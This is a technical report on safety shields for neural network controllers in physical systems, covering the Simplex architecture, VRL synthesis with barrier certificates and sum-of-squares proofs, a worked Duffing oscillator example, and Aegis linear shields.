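# Safety shields for neural network controllers: how they are synthesised and what it costs to renew them when the network is retrained

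## What a safety shield does and what it needs to know

A safety shield is a small program that sits between a neural network controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the network proposes and substitutes another if the proposed one could lead to an unsafe state. A trained network can steer a vehicle or balance a robot very well even though nobody can prove that it will never do something dangerous, but a shield is simple enough to prove things about. Control engineers call the wider family of these devices run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft.

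Developers retrain their networks, often many times, and a shield is less useful if they must build and prove a new one each time. Whether they need a new shield depends on which facts the old one relies on, and these are easiest to see in a small example.

### A pendulum and its network

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on its pivot and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a running example. The state s is two numbers, the rod's angle η from upright and its angular velocity ω. The action a is one number, the push the controller gives the rod. The controller chooses an action at fixed time steps, every 0.01 seconds in the paper's simulations, and holds it constant in between.

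A dynamics model says which state follows from a state and an action. For the pendulum it is a differential equation, ṡ = f(s, a), which gives the rates at which angle and velocity change for a rod of known mass and length. To get from one time step to the next, Zhu and colleagues multiply the current rate of change by the length t of the step (Euler's method):

s′ = s + f(s, a) · t

The description also includes a set of initial states, in which η and ω both lie between −20° and 20°, and a set of unsafe states, in which either has reached 90° or −90°. The safety property is that a system started in any initial state never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs.

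The controller is a neural policy, a trained network that maps the state to an action. Reinforcement learning produces it by trial and error. The training program runs the network in simulation, scores each run with a reward, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. This total is a poor measure of the worst case, because a few falls barely change the average of a thousand good runs. Zhu and colleagues trained a pendulum network under a stricter rule, which counted any angle beyond 23° as unsafe, then simulated it 1,000 times for 5,000 steps each and counted 60 failures. Even zero failures would not have proved the network safe, because zero failures in 1,000 independent runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and each run covers only 50 seconds of operation.

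Proving the network itself safe is hard because a controller runs in a loop, where each action changes the next input. Verification tools can bound a network's outputs over a set of inputs, but the bounds are loose, and each step adds to the looseness of the last. Over an unlimited time, the estimate tends to grow until it proves nothing. The pendulum network is small by present standards, but it has 48,000 weights between its two hidden layers. Zhu and colleagues found the leading verifiers of the time ineffective on problems of this kind. The tools have improved since, but Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, still judge that most methods either do not scale to the networks in use or do not cover an infinite horizon. Such methods also need access to the weights, which an outside supplier may not provide, and a proof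 about one set of weights no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

### The loop and the safety argument

A shield avoids the problem by leaving the network unproved and checking its actions one at a time. At every time step it does the following:

1. It reads the current state s.
2. It receives the action a that the network proposes.
3. It uses the dynamics model to predict the next state s′.
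4. If s′ lies inside a certain trusted set of states, it passes a on to the machine. Otherwise it sends the action of a simple fallback controller instead.

A time step at which the shield replaces the network's action counts as one intervention.

A shield depends on its trusted set, which must exclude states that are not yet unsafe but from which no action can prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Under their equations, a car at distance d from the wall, approaching at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most one unit of speed per unit of time, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d. At distance 8, the highest safe speed is therefore 4. A car moving at speed 5 at that distance will crash even under full braking, so a shield that checked only for contact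 with the wall would intervene too late.

The trusted set must be an inductive invariant, which means that it contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves it under the fallback controller. For the approaching car, the fallback controller can be full braking and the set can be all states with v² ≤ 2d. Full braking reduces v² and 2d at the same rate, so if the inequality holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. v² − 2d is positive on the unsafe states beyond the wall and zero or negative throughout the trusted set. A function whose sign separates the states in this way is called a barrier certificate. The pendulum's fallback controller can be almost as simple. For the 90° rule, Zhu and colleagues use a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against the lean and the swing in fixed proportions.

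Write φ for the invariant. The pair of φ and fallback controller keeps the system safe by a short induction:

1. The system starts inside φ, because φ contains every initial state.
2. Suppose the state at some time step lies inside φ. If the network's action leads to another state inside φ, the shield passes it and the system remains in φ. If it leads outside, the shield applies the fallback controller, which keeps the system in φ by the definition of an inductive invariant.
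3. The state at the next time step therefore lies in φ as well, and so does every state after it. Since φ contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

This argument does not depend on the network's weights, training or quality. The induction would also hold for a badly trained network, a random number generator or a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with a case involving a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In their formal problem statement, Corsi and colleagues ask for a shield that keeps the system safe under every learned controller.

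Hobbs and colleagues state that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, their term for the unproved component. The proof also covers a retrained network as long as φ, the fallback controller and the dynamics model are unchanged. The number of interventions may change, because a retrained network may steer towards the edge of φ more often than the old one did. Some shields also contain parts fitted to one network. VRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, derives its fallback formula from the trained network, so the formula may suit a later network less well even though the proof still covers that network.

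### What the guarantee rests on

This kind of shield needs a list of unsafe states, a list of initial states, the limits on the machine's actions, a dynamics model and a correct reading of the current state. It does not need the reward function or the structure of the network.

The dynamics model is the most vulnerable of these, because real machines deviate from their equations. Hobbs and colleagues state that a large deviation invalidates any guarantee derived from the model. Even the pendulum model is approximate in two ways. Zhu and colleagues replace the non-polynomial terms in the physics with polynomials, and they use Euler's method, which they acknowledge can be a poor match where the dynamics are highly nonlinear. The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the equations and require the fallback controller to keep the system inside φ for every disturbance within the bound.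 This protects against modest errors but generally makes φ smaller. The model need not be detailed, however. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a coarse abstraction with finitely many states and require only that it be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do.

Engineers do not always have to write φ down in advance. The shield can instead simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state for a limited time, and check that the path avoids every unsafe state and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this approach copes better with complex, high-dimensional systems, and a change in the dynamics means updating the simulation instead of computing a new invariant. However, it takes more computation at run time, and long forecasts are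 more sensitive to noise. An invariant computed beforehand takes little computation to check, but it can be intractable to find for a large system, and the one found is often much smaller than it could be.

The size of the invariant matters because it limits how much freedom the shield can leave the network. This freedom is called permissiveness, and a more permissive shield overrides fewer safe actions. A shield that braked at every time step would satisfy the induction above but make the car useless. For the car, v² ≤ 2d describes the largest set of approaching states that any controller could keep safe, so a shield built on it overrides the network only when necessary. Most computed invariants are smaller than the largest possible set, but they can still be good enough. In the 23° pendulum test, the shield of Zhu and colleagues prevented every failure with 65 interventions in five million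 time steps.

### Shields in training, and shields that tolerate some risk

The pendulum shield is added to a network after training. A shield can also operate during training, when the network tries actions more or less at random and a physical machine could be damaged. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to work in both periods. In their design, it can go either before the network, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it corrects any choice that would break the rule.

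The terms for types of shielding are easy to confuse. Corsi and colleagues write "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding during deployment. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use almost the same words for offering the controller a list of actions and correcting its choice. A "post-shield" in their sense may well be used during training.

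Shields also differ in how much risk they tolerate. A deterministic shield always gives the same output for the same state and proposed action, and aims to exclude unsafe states altogether. Heck and colleagues call shields with that aim classical, and say that they are safe and never block a controller that already obeys the safety rule. But if outcomes depend on chance and every action carries a tiny probability of disaster, a classical shield may have to block most actions.

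Probabilistic shields accept a stated level of risk instead, and in general they cannot be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose the rule allows a 50% chance of disaster, and a coin toss sends the system to one of two states, each of which offers a risky action that always leads to disaster. A controller that takes the risky action in only one of the states obeys the rule, but a controller that takes it in both meets disaster every time. The shield observes only the state that came up, so it cannot distinguish these controllers. If it allows the risky action in both states, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a controller that was within the rule. The common practical version blocks an action when it raises the probability of disaster by more than a chosen factor, but this does not guarantee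 any overall limit on the risk. This report considers the renewal of deterministic shields only.

### Where the idea came from

The design predates its use with neural networks. In the early 1990s a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which simple, well-tested software guards complex software that performs better but is less reliable. *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues, 1993) presented the work as protection against software faults. The group already had a fuzzy-logic controller running under guard and intended to try one based on a neural network. They also had trouble with measurement noise, as shields still do. In an experiment balancing a ball on a beam, noise in the ball's measured velocity upset the decision about when to switch controllers, and they had to add a program that estimated the velocity more steadily.

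Safe upgrading soon became Simplex's declared purpose. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wrote that factories and defence systems kept outdated software because any change might bring the whole operation down. The standard safeguard, several computers that vote on each output, made upgrading harder because of what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new software makes the system fail. Simplex avoids the paradox by checking whether the machine stays within its safety limits, rather than whether the new software's output matches the old. To demonstrate this, the group used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control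 program while it ran, with any bugs they liked. The group reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) gave the same purpose in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, which was to let engineers change control software safely while the system is running. A retrained network is such an upgrade, so Simplex was meant for the case considered here. Lui Sha later explained in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is safe to execute a command that nobody can show to be correct, as long as the resulting state stays within the simple controller's stability margin. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is supposed to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

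In Simplex, engineers supply the safety controller. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, showed how to generate the guard automatically from a short list of properties, and called it a "shield". They worked on digital hardware, and one of their examples is a traffic light controller that must never show green to both roads and must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield could meet those rules by holding every light at red, so they also required minimum interference, which means that the shield may alter an output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. They concentrated on "generic" shields, which are synthesised without using the internals of the design they will guard, and they list robustness to later design changes among the advantages.

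Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning two years later, computing the shield as the winning strategy in a game against the environment. Their games have finitely many states, but a pendulum's angle and velocity vary continuously. Zhu and colleagues handled continuous states and actions by using the trained network to guide the search for a fallback controller they could prove safe.

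## Deriving a shield from a trained network

VRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, produces the fallback controller and the invariant φ, the two parts of the pendulum shield that were assumed in the earlier example. Besides the inputs that any such shield needs, it requires an already trained network and a way to obtain the network's action for any chosen state. It does not need the weights, so Zhu and colleagues call the network an "oracle".

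The procedure fits a simple program to the network's actions, then tries to prove that the program is safe. If the proof fails, it repeats both steps for a smaller set of initial states, and continues until it has enough programs to cover every initial state. Together these programs form the fallback controller.

### Fitting a simple program

The user first chooses a program template, a formula with blanks where the coefficients will go. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, Zhu and colleagues use

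P(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω

and the task is to find θ₁ and θ₂. For a system with n state variables the template is θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θₙ₊₁, and they use this linear form for every system they test. A linear function cannot reproduce everything a network does, but a fallback controller only has to keep the system safe. They point to earlier experiments in which a robot under a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. That linear functions suffice for safety is their working hypothesis, and the proof step tests it for each system.

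To score a choice of coefficients, VRL runs the program in simulation and records the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T that it passes through. At each of these states it compares the program's action with the action of the network π. The score of one run h is

d(h) = Σₜ −‖P(sₜ) − π(sₜ)‖, with −MAX in place of the term wherever sₜ is unsafe

where MAX is a large constant. A perfect imitation that never met an unsafe state would score zero, and every other run scores less. VRL looks for the coefficients that give the highest total over a batch of runs.

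The comparison uses states from runs of the program rather than the network. The program is an imperfect copy, so it drifts into states that the network rarely visits, and a comparison on the network's own runs would give it no guidance there. Without the penalty, a program that copied a faulty network exactly, including its falls, would get the best possible score. The penalty lets the program score better by departing from the network wherever imitation leads to a fall. But it applies only to the runs that VRL simulates, so a good score does not prove that the program is safe.

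The score depends on the coefficients through whole simulated runs, which makes its slope awkward to calculate. VRL estimates the slope by trial instead. It starts with all coefficients at zero. In each round it draws a random direction δ, moves the coefficients a small distance ν along δ and the same distance the opposite way, and simulates a batch of runs for each. It then applies the update

θ ← θ + α · [(d(θ + νδ) − d(θ − νδ)) / ν] · δ

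where α is a fixed learning rate. Suppose that ν is 0.1, that the runs with θ + νδ score −40 and that the runs with θ − νδ score −60. The bracket is then 200, and with α = 0.001 the coefficients move by 0.2δ, towards the better of the two trials. Had the scores been the other way round, they would have moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. A single step can be a poor one, but on average the steps follow the slope of the score. The search stops when the coefficients settle. For the pendulum under the 90° rule they settled at −12.05 and −5.87, which are the coefficients of the fallback controller given earlier.

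### Proving the program safe

To prove the program safe, VRL searches for a barrier certificate. The idea comes from Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, who used the zero level of a function to separate the unsafe region from every path the system can take. In VRL the function is a polynomial E of the state, and it must meet three conditions:

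1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one time step.

The invariant φ is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0. The second condition ensures that the system starts inside φ, and the third ensures that E never rises along a run, so E never becomes positive. Since the first condition requires E to be positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. The network π appears in none of the three conditions and affects the proof only by influencing which program VRL tries to prove safe.

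The third condition is stricter than necessary. It forbids E from rising from −50 to −10 in one step, even though the system would still be inside φ. This rules out some valid certificates but makes VRL's search easier. All three conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients of E, so the average of any two valid certificates is also valid. The problem is therefore convex, and good solvers exist for problems of this kind. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) uses a looser condition, under which the function must decrease at the boundary of the invariant but may rise elsewhere within limits. This condition multiplies the unknown certificate by a second unknown polynomial, and solving for both at once is NP-hard, so in practice the computation can become infeasible as the system gets larger.

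The user sets a maximum degree for E, and VRL includes every product of state variables up to that degree. With two variables and degree four, E has 15 unknown coefficients.

Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative over infinitely many states. Hall (2019), in *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials*, notes that this is already hard to decide for polynomials of degree four. Sum-of-squares solving replaces it with a stricter requirement that a computer can check efficiently, namely that the polynomial equal a sum of squares of other polynomials. Such a sum can never be negative. For example,

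x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²

To find such a sum, the solver puts the monomials up to half the degree of the polynomial p into a vector m. It then looks for a symmetric matrix Q that satisfies p = mᵀQm and is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. In the example, m is (x, y) and Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The search for Q is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem.

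VRL's conditions apply only to parts of the state space, and sum-of-squares methods usually handle this with multipliers. Suppose that the initial states are those with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2. The solver looks for polynomials σ₁ and σ₂, both sums of squares, that make

−E − σ₁ · (2.5² − x²) − σ₂ · (2² − y²)

a sum of squares too. Inside the rectangle both brackets are positive or zero, so −E cannot be negative there, which is the second condition. Outside the rectangle at least one bracket is negative and E is free to be positive. The solver finds the coefficients of E and of the multipliers together.

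Every polynomial that is a sum of squares is non-negative, but some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. *SOSTOOLS Version 4.00 Sum of Squares Optimization Toolbox for MATLAB* (2013), a software manual, lists three cases in which the two properties are equivalent: polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. In other cases the solver can miss a certificate that exists, although the manual adds that in practice replacing non-negativity with the sum-of-squares condition often gives the exact answer.

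### Adding branches when the proof fails

One linear program may not be provably safe from every initial state. The solver then reports that it has found no certificate, but it cannot point to a run that ends in failure, which is what counterexample-guided synthesis normally uses to improve the next proposal. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion of counterexample: an initial state for which they do not yet have a proof. Their loop works as follows:

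1. Pick an initial state s₀ that lies outside every invariant found so far.
2. Draw a box around s₀, at first large enough to contain all the initial states.
3. Fit a program to the network using only the initial states inside the box, and search for a certificate for that program and those states.
4. If the search fails, halve the radius of the box and return to step 3.
5. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant. Stop if the stored invariants now contain every initial state, and otherwise return to step 1.

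A smaller box makes both tasks easier, because the program has to handle a narrower range of starting conditions and E has to be non-positive on a smaller set. The resulting invariant can extend well beyond the box, so a few branches may be enough to cover the initial set.

The output is a program with conditional branches. If E₁(s) ≤ 0, it applies the first formula, P₁. Otherwise, if E₂(s) ≤ 0, it applies P₂, and so on. If the state is outside all the invariants, the program aborts. The user does not have to plan these branches, because the loop adds them as needed.

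The method's soundness theorem is that if the loop terminates, the union of the stored invariants φ₁, φ₂, … is an inductive invariant for the combined program, which therefore never reaches an unsafe state. If the current state is in φ₁, the program applies P₁, and the next state is also in φ₁. If the current state is in φ₂ but not in φ₁, the program applies P₂, and the next state is in φ₂. If that next state is also in φ₁, the program applies P₁ from there. The system stays in the union in every case, and the same reasoning extends to any number of branches.

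It also follows that control can pass only to an earlier branch. When a three-branch program runs without the network, it switches at most twice, so it cannot alternate between formulas. The program never reaches the abort line as long as the real system follows the model.

### A worked example: the Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The state is the position x and the velocity y, and the equations are

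ẋ = y
ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The term −0.6y is friction, −x − x³ is the pull of the spring, and a is the control action. The initial states are those with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2. A state is unsafe if |x| or |y| exceeds 5. The network's task is to bring the weight to rest at the origin. The program template is θ₁x + θ₂y, and E may have degree up to four.

The loop first picks the initial state x = −0.46, y = −0.36. It finds no certificate for the whole initial set but succeeds on a box around this state, with the program

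P₁(x, y) = 0.39x − 1.41y

and the certificate

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

P₁ mainly adds friction, since it pushes against the velocity. The third condition is easy to check at a single point. At x = 1, y = 1, the program's action is −1.02 and the velocity changes at a rate of −3.62. After a time step of 0.01, the state is x = 1.01, y = 0.9638, and E₁ has fallen from about −473.7 to about −477.6. The solver must prove that E₁ does not rise, for all transitions at once.

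Next the loop looks for an initial state outside φ₁ and finds x = 2.249, y = 2. There the terms of E₁ other than the constant add up to about 1,809, and subtracting 680 leaves about +1,129. The first proof therefore does not cover this state. Starting from it, the loop fits a second program,

P₂(x, y) = 0.88x − 2.34y

with the certificate

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

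At x = 2.249, y = 2 the terms other than the constant now come to about 455, so E₂ is about −164 and the second invariant contains the state. The loop then stops, because φ₁ and φ₂ between them contain every initial state. The values of both polynomials at a few states show how the two invariants divide the work:

| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Invariant that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.46, −0.36), the first state picked | −665 | −611 | both |
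| (2.249, 2), the counterexample | +1,129 | −164 | φ₂ |
| (2.5, 2), a corner of the initial set | +1,678 | −7 | φ₂ |
| (−2.5, −2), the opposite corner | −1 | +213 | φ₁ |
| (0, 6), an unsafe state | +1,599 | +771 | neither |

Two of the margins are small. The printed coefficients are rounded to one decimal place, and at the corner (−2.5, −2) that rounding could change the sign of E₁, so anyone deploying this shield would need the full coefficients.

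### The shield at run time

Once the loop has finished, the shield predicts the next state s′ under the network's action and passes the action on if s′ lies in φ. Otherwise it applies the synthesised program to the current state. If the program has two branches, s′ lies in φ when E₁(s′) ≤ 0 or E₂(s′) ≤ 0.

When the oscillator is at the corner x = 2.5, y = 2, with time steps of 0.01, its next position is 2.52 whatever the network does, and its next velocity is about 1.81 + 0.01a, where a is the action. If the network proposes a = 5, E₂ at the predicted state is about −15 and the shield accepts the action. If the network proposes a hard outward push of a = 20, E₂ is about +9 and E₁ is far above zero, so the shield rejects the action. Because the current state lies in φ₂ but not in φ₁, the shield applies P₂ instead, whose action is 0.88 · 2.5 − 2.34 · 2 = −2.48. This lowers E₂ to about −26.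 At this corner, the shield accepts outward pushes of up to about 14.

In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) print a VRL shield for a quadcopter that has the same form with a single branch. Its certificate is a polynomial with 15 terms in the aircraft's angle and angular velocity, and its fallback is −0.12η − 0.97ω. When the certificate is positive at the predicted state, the shield overrides the network because, as Zhu and colleagues put it, nobody has a proof that the state is safe. Shi, He and colleagues overstate this when they say that the system would inevitably become unsafe if it went there. In the oscillator example, the push of 20 would have produced a velocity of about 2.01, and the calculation does not rule out recovery from that state.

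### What a failed proof means, and other limits

In the oscillator, the second program, P₂, is safe from the corner (−2.5, −2), but its proof does not cover that state because E₂ is +213 there. Reversing the signs of both x and y reverses the sign of every term in the equations of motion and of P₂'s action, so the mirror image of any run is also a run. The unsafe set is symmetric too. Since P₂ is provably safe from (2.5, 2), it is also safe from (−2.5, −2).

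With the printed coefficients, φ₂ contains every initial state with x ≥ 0 and its mirror image contains the rest, so P₂ alone would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues' statement that neither program enforces safety by itself on all initial states is true of the certificate that the solver found for P₂, but not of P₂ itself. The number of branches in a VRL program is therefore weak evidence of how many formulas the system needs.

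A search for a certificate can fail because the program is unsafe, because E would need a higher degree, or because the right polynomial exists but the sum-of-squares condition excludes it. Hall gives examples for Lyapunov functions, which are closely related to barrier certificates and are used to prove that a system settles at a rest point. For a model of a jet engine, a search found no suitable polynomial of degree two but found one of degree four. The simple system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y has a stable rest point, but no polynomial of any degree can prove it, so the proof uses a logarithm.

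The loop may also run forever. If it picks an initial state from which no program in the template can be proved safe, it keeps halving the box indefinitely, and there is no limit on the number of counterexamples it may have to handle. The loop finished on all 15 systems in the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Two of those researchers, Xiong and Jagannathan, later reported worse results on a different set of problems in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They ran the VRL tool on 20 linear systems with random disturbances, and after an hour it had found no verified controller for 13 of them. Many of these were large systems made by stacking copies of a small one, and a timeout does not show that the loop would never have finished.

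The user has to choose both the program template and the degree of E. If the degree is too low, no certificate exists, and if it is too high, the problem becomes too large for the solver. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in sixteen. The dynamics can also raise the degree of the terms the solver has to handle. The oscillator's equations contain a cubic term, so evaluating an E of degree four at the next state can produce terms of degree twelve in the third condition.

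Ren and Zhao try to avoid the choice of degree by training a language model to write certificates. They made each training example by inventing a certificate and then constructing a system that it fits. When the model proposes a certificate for a new system, a sum-of-squares solver checks it, so a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't compromise safety. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over the traditional numerical search. Their method covers only the proof step, for a system whose controller is already fixed, and somebody would still have to supply the fallback program.

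VRL also uses the dynamics model twice, in the third condition and in the shield's run-time prediction, so an error in the model can both invalidate the proof and cause the check that relies on it to give the wrong result. Zhu and colleagues allow for modest errors by including a bounded disturbance in the third condition, and they suggest inferring unknown dynamics from experiments on the running system. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the inferred model and of the bound on its error.

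### Why imitate a network

The fallback controller is a simple formula, so Zhu and colleagues tried training it directly, without a network, on the pendulum. They also required the action to stay between −1 and 1, as it might have to on a machine with little power. They used both reinforcement learning and random search, with many learning rates and rewards, but never obtained a linear program that met this requirement. They attribute this failure to overfitting. The same learning algorithms work much better on networks, and when they used a trained network as the oracle, they quickly found a linear program that met the requirement.

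A likely reason is that the network gives the search more information. A reward grades a run as a whole, so the search has to determine which actions led to it, whereas the network supplies a target action for every state the program visits. The failed attempts suggest that direct training is unreliable, but they don't show that it cannot work. The evidence is also thin, because the authors give no numbers for these attempts and describe only one system.

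The other reason to imitate the network is to make the shield more permissive. A program that acts like the network tends to keep the system in the same region, so an invariant proved for that program is likely to contain the states where the network operates. A fallback controller designed without reference to the network could be just as safe, but its invariant might exclude many of those states, and the shield would then override many harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect a shield derived from the network to interrupt it rarely.

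Imitation can also make a controller's safety harder to prove, because networks are usually trained for other goals besides safety. Xiong and Jagannathan demonstrated this with two pendulum networks. They rewarded one only for safety, defined as keeping the rod within 90° of upright, and the other for both safety and keeping the rod moving. They derived 50 linear controllers from each network by imitation and tried to verify them with the VRL tool. It verified 35 of the controllers derived from the first network and none of those derived from the second. The test covers one small system, and a controller that fails verification may still be safe. But the difference is large, and most practical networks, like the second one, are trained to perform a task as well as to stay safe.

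Xiong and Jagannathan instead derive the fallback controllers from the dynamics model. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of the system's deviation from a target state and the effort used to correct it. Engineers can compute one directly from a linear model, without training a network. Zhu and colleagues had objected to this option because the LQR calculation ignores unsafe states, and in their experiments the resulting controllers regularly broke the safety rules. Xiong and Jagannathan address this problem by generating many such controllers, with randomly varied weights and dynamics, and searching for a sequence of them that passes verification. Their main proof covers a fixed number of time steps, 500 or 1,000 in most of their tests, whereas a VRL certificate covers unlimited time. No part of the shield is fitted to a network, however,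 so they can finish it before anyone trains one.

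## Building a simpler shield from linear functions

At every time step, a VRL shield predicts the next state and evaluates at least one polynomial, which for the quadcopter has 15 terms. Aegis, the method of Shi and colleagues, needs neither the prediction nor the polynomial at run time. Its shield works out the action K that a simple linear controller would take in the current state and compares it with the network's action a:

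K = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

If |a − K| > λ, apply K. Otherwise, apply a.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the state variables, and Aegis has to find the coefficients θ and the threshold λ. For the quadcopter, it found K = −0.48η − 1.29ω and λ = 0.59. This shield therefore has three numbers, compared with 17 in the VRL shield.

VRL tests where an action leads, while Aegis tests how far the action is from the linear controller's choice. Either shield can therefore intervene when the other does not. When the quadcopter is level and not rotating, K is zero, so the Aegis shield overrides an action of 0.7. The VRL certificate is about −16 at that state, far from the point at which its shield would intervene. At an angle of 1.2 radians with no rotation, still inside the limit of about 1.57, the VRL certificate is about +10, and the VRL shield rejects any action predicted to lead there. At the same angle, the Aegis shield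 passes every action between −1.17 and 0.01. Shi and colleagues report that, on balance, their shields intervene less often than VRL's, and that they add less overhead at run time and are quicker to synthesise.

They also tried to simplify VRL directly, by restricting its certificates to degree one, but the synthesis never converged. For a system with limits on both sides it could not have done. A linear function that is positive at +40° and at −40° is also positive at 0°, halfway between them, so it cannot separate an upright pendulum from one that has fallen either way. Aegis therefore needs a different kind of proof. It works in five steps:

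1. Estimate a linear model of the machine.
2. Compute a first linear controller from the model.
3. Compute the set of states from which that controller stays safe.
4. If the set misses any initial state, adjust the controller and return to step 3.
5. Choose the threshold λ by simulating the network and the linear controller together.

The network plays no part until step 5.

### Estimating a linear model

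Aegis assumes that the state changes at a rate f(s, a) ≈ As + Ba, where A and B are constant matrices. It estimates these matrices by numerical differentiation, which requires a way to evaluate f at chosen states and actions but not the equations of motion. For each state or action variable, it evaluates f twice, once with the variable raised by a tiny amount ε and once with it lowered by ε, and divides the difference between the results by 2ε. The pendulum has two state variables and one action, so six evaluations are enough.

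The approximation is meant for an equilibrium, a state and action at which nothing changes. Elsewhere, a correct linear approximation also has a constant term, which the formula As + Ba leaves out. This omission can cause a large error, although Shi and colleagues did not test this. In the Duffing oscillator, for example, the spring force is −x − x³. At x = 2.5, the force is about −18.1 and its slope is −19.75, so a model that kept only the slope would give a force of −19.75 × 2.5, or about −49.4.

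In their experiments, Shi and colleagues nevertheless estimated the model at a randomly chosen initial state, because engineers may not know the equilibrium in advance. They then ran the real and estimated dynamics for 5,000 time steps and compared the states. The error averaged 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ across eight systems, and 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they used the true equilibrium. They conclude that the choice of point makes little practical difference. But their networks settle these systems in about 13 time steps on average. If the comparison runs settled as quickly, nearly all of the 5,000 states were close to rest, where a linear model is most accurate. The average error would then be weak evidence of the model's accuracy at the edge of the safe region, where the proof depends on the model most.

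### Computing a first controller

With time steps of length t, the linear model gives the next state as s′ = Ms + Na, where M = I + tA and N = tB. Aegis then computes a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises the total cost

J = Σ (sᵀQs + aᵀRa)

over all future time steps. The user chooses the matrices Q and R, which set the penalties for being away from the target state and for using large actions. The remaining cost from any state turns out to have the form sᵀPs, and the best action is

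a = −Gs, with G = (R + NᵀPN)⁻¹NᵀPM

A standard solver finds P by repeating the calculation backwards in time until the answer stops changing. Suppose a single state variable grows by 20% per step without control, so that M = 1.2, and let N, Q and R all equal 1. Then P is about 1.95 and G about 0.79, and the controlled state shrinks to about 41% of its previous size at each step.

As Zhu and colleagues objected, the cost J ignores unsafe states, so Aegis treats the result only as a starting point.

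### Finding the states the controller can keep safe

Aegis checks the controller by computing its maximal output admissible set, which contains every state from which the controller, acting alone on the linear model, keeps the system within its limits for ever. *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, 2023) describes the usual way to build this set. The method starts with the limits, then adds the requirement that the state still meets them after one step, then after two, and so on. At each stage, a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, determines whether the new requirements exclude any more states. The set is complete when they exclude none.

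A small invented system shows the procedure. Suppose that under its linear controller

x′ = 0.5x + y and y′ = 0.4y

and that the safe states are those with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. The state (0.8, 0.8) is safe now, but x will be 1.2 after one step, so the set must exclude it. The first new requirement is |0.5x + y| ≤ 1. After two steps x becomes 0.25x + 0.9y, and the linear program finds that this can't exceed 0.9 for any state that meets the earlier requirements. The limit on y adds nothing either, because y shrinks at every step. The procedure therefore stops, and three pairs of inequalities describe safety over unlimited time.

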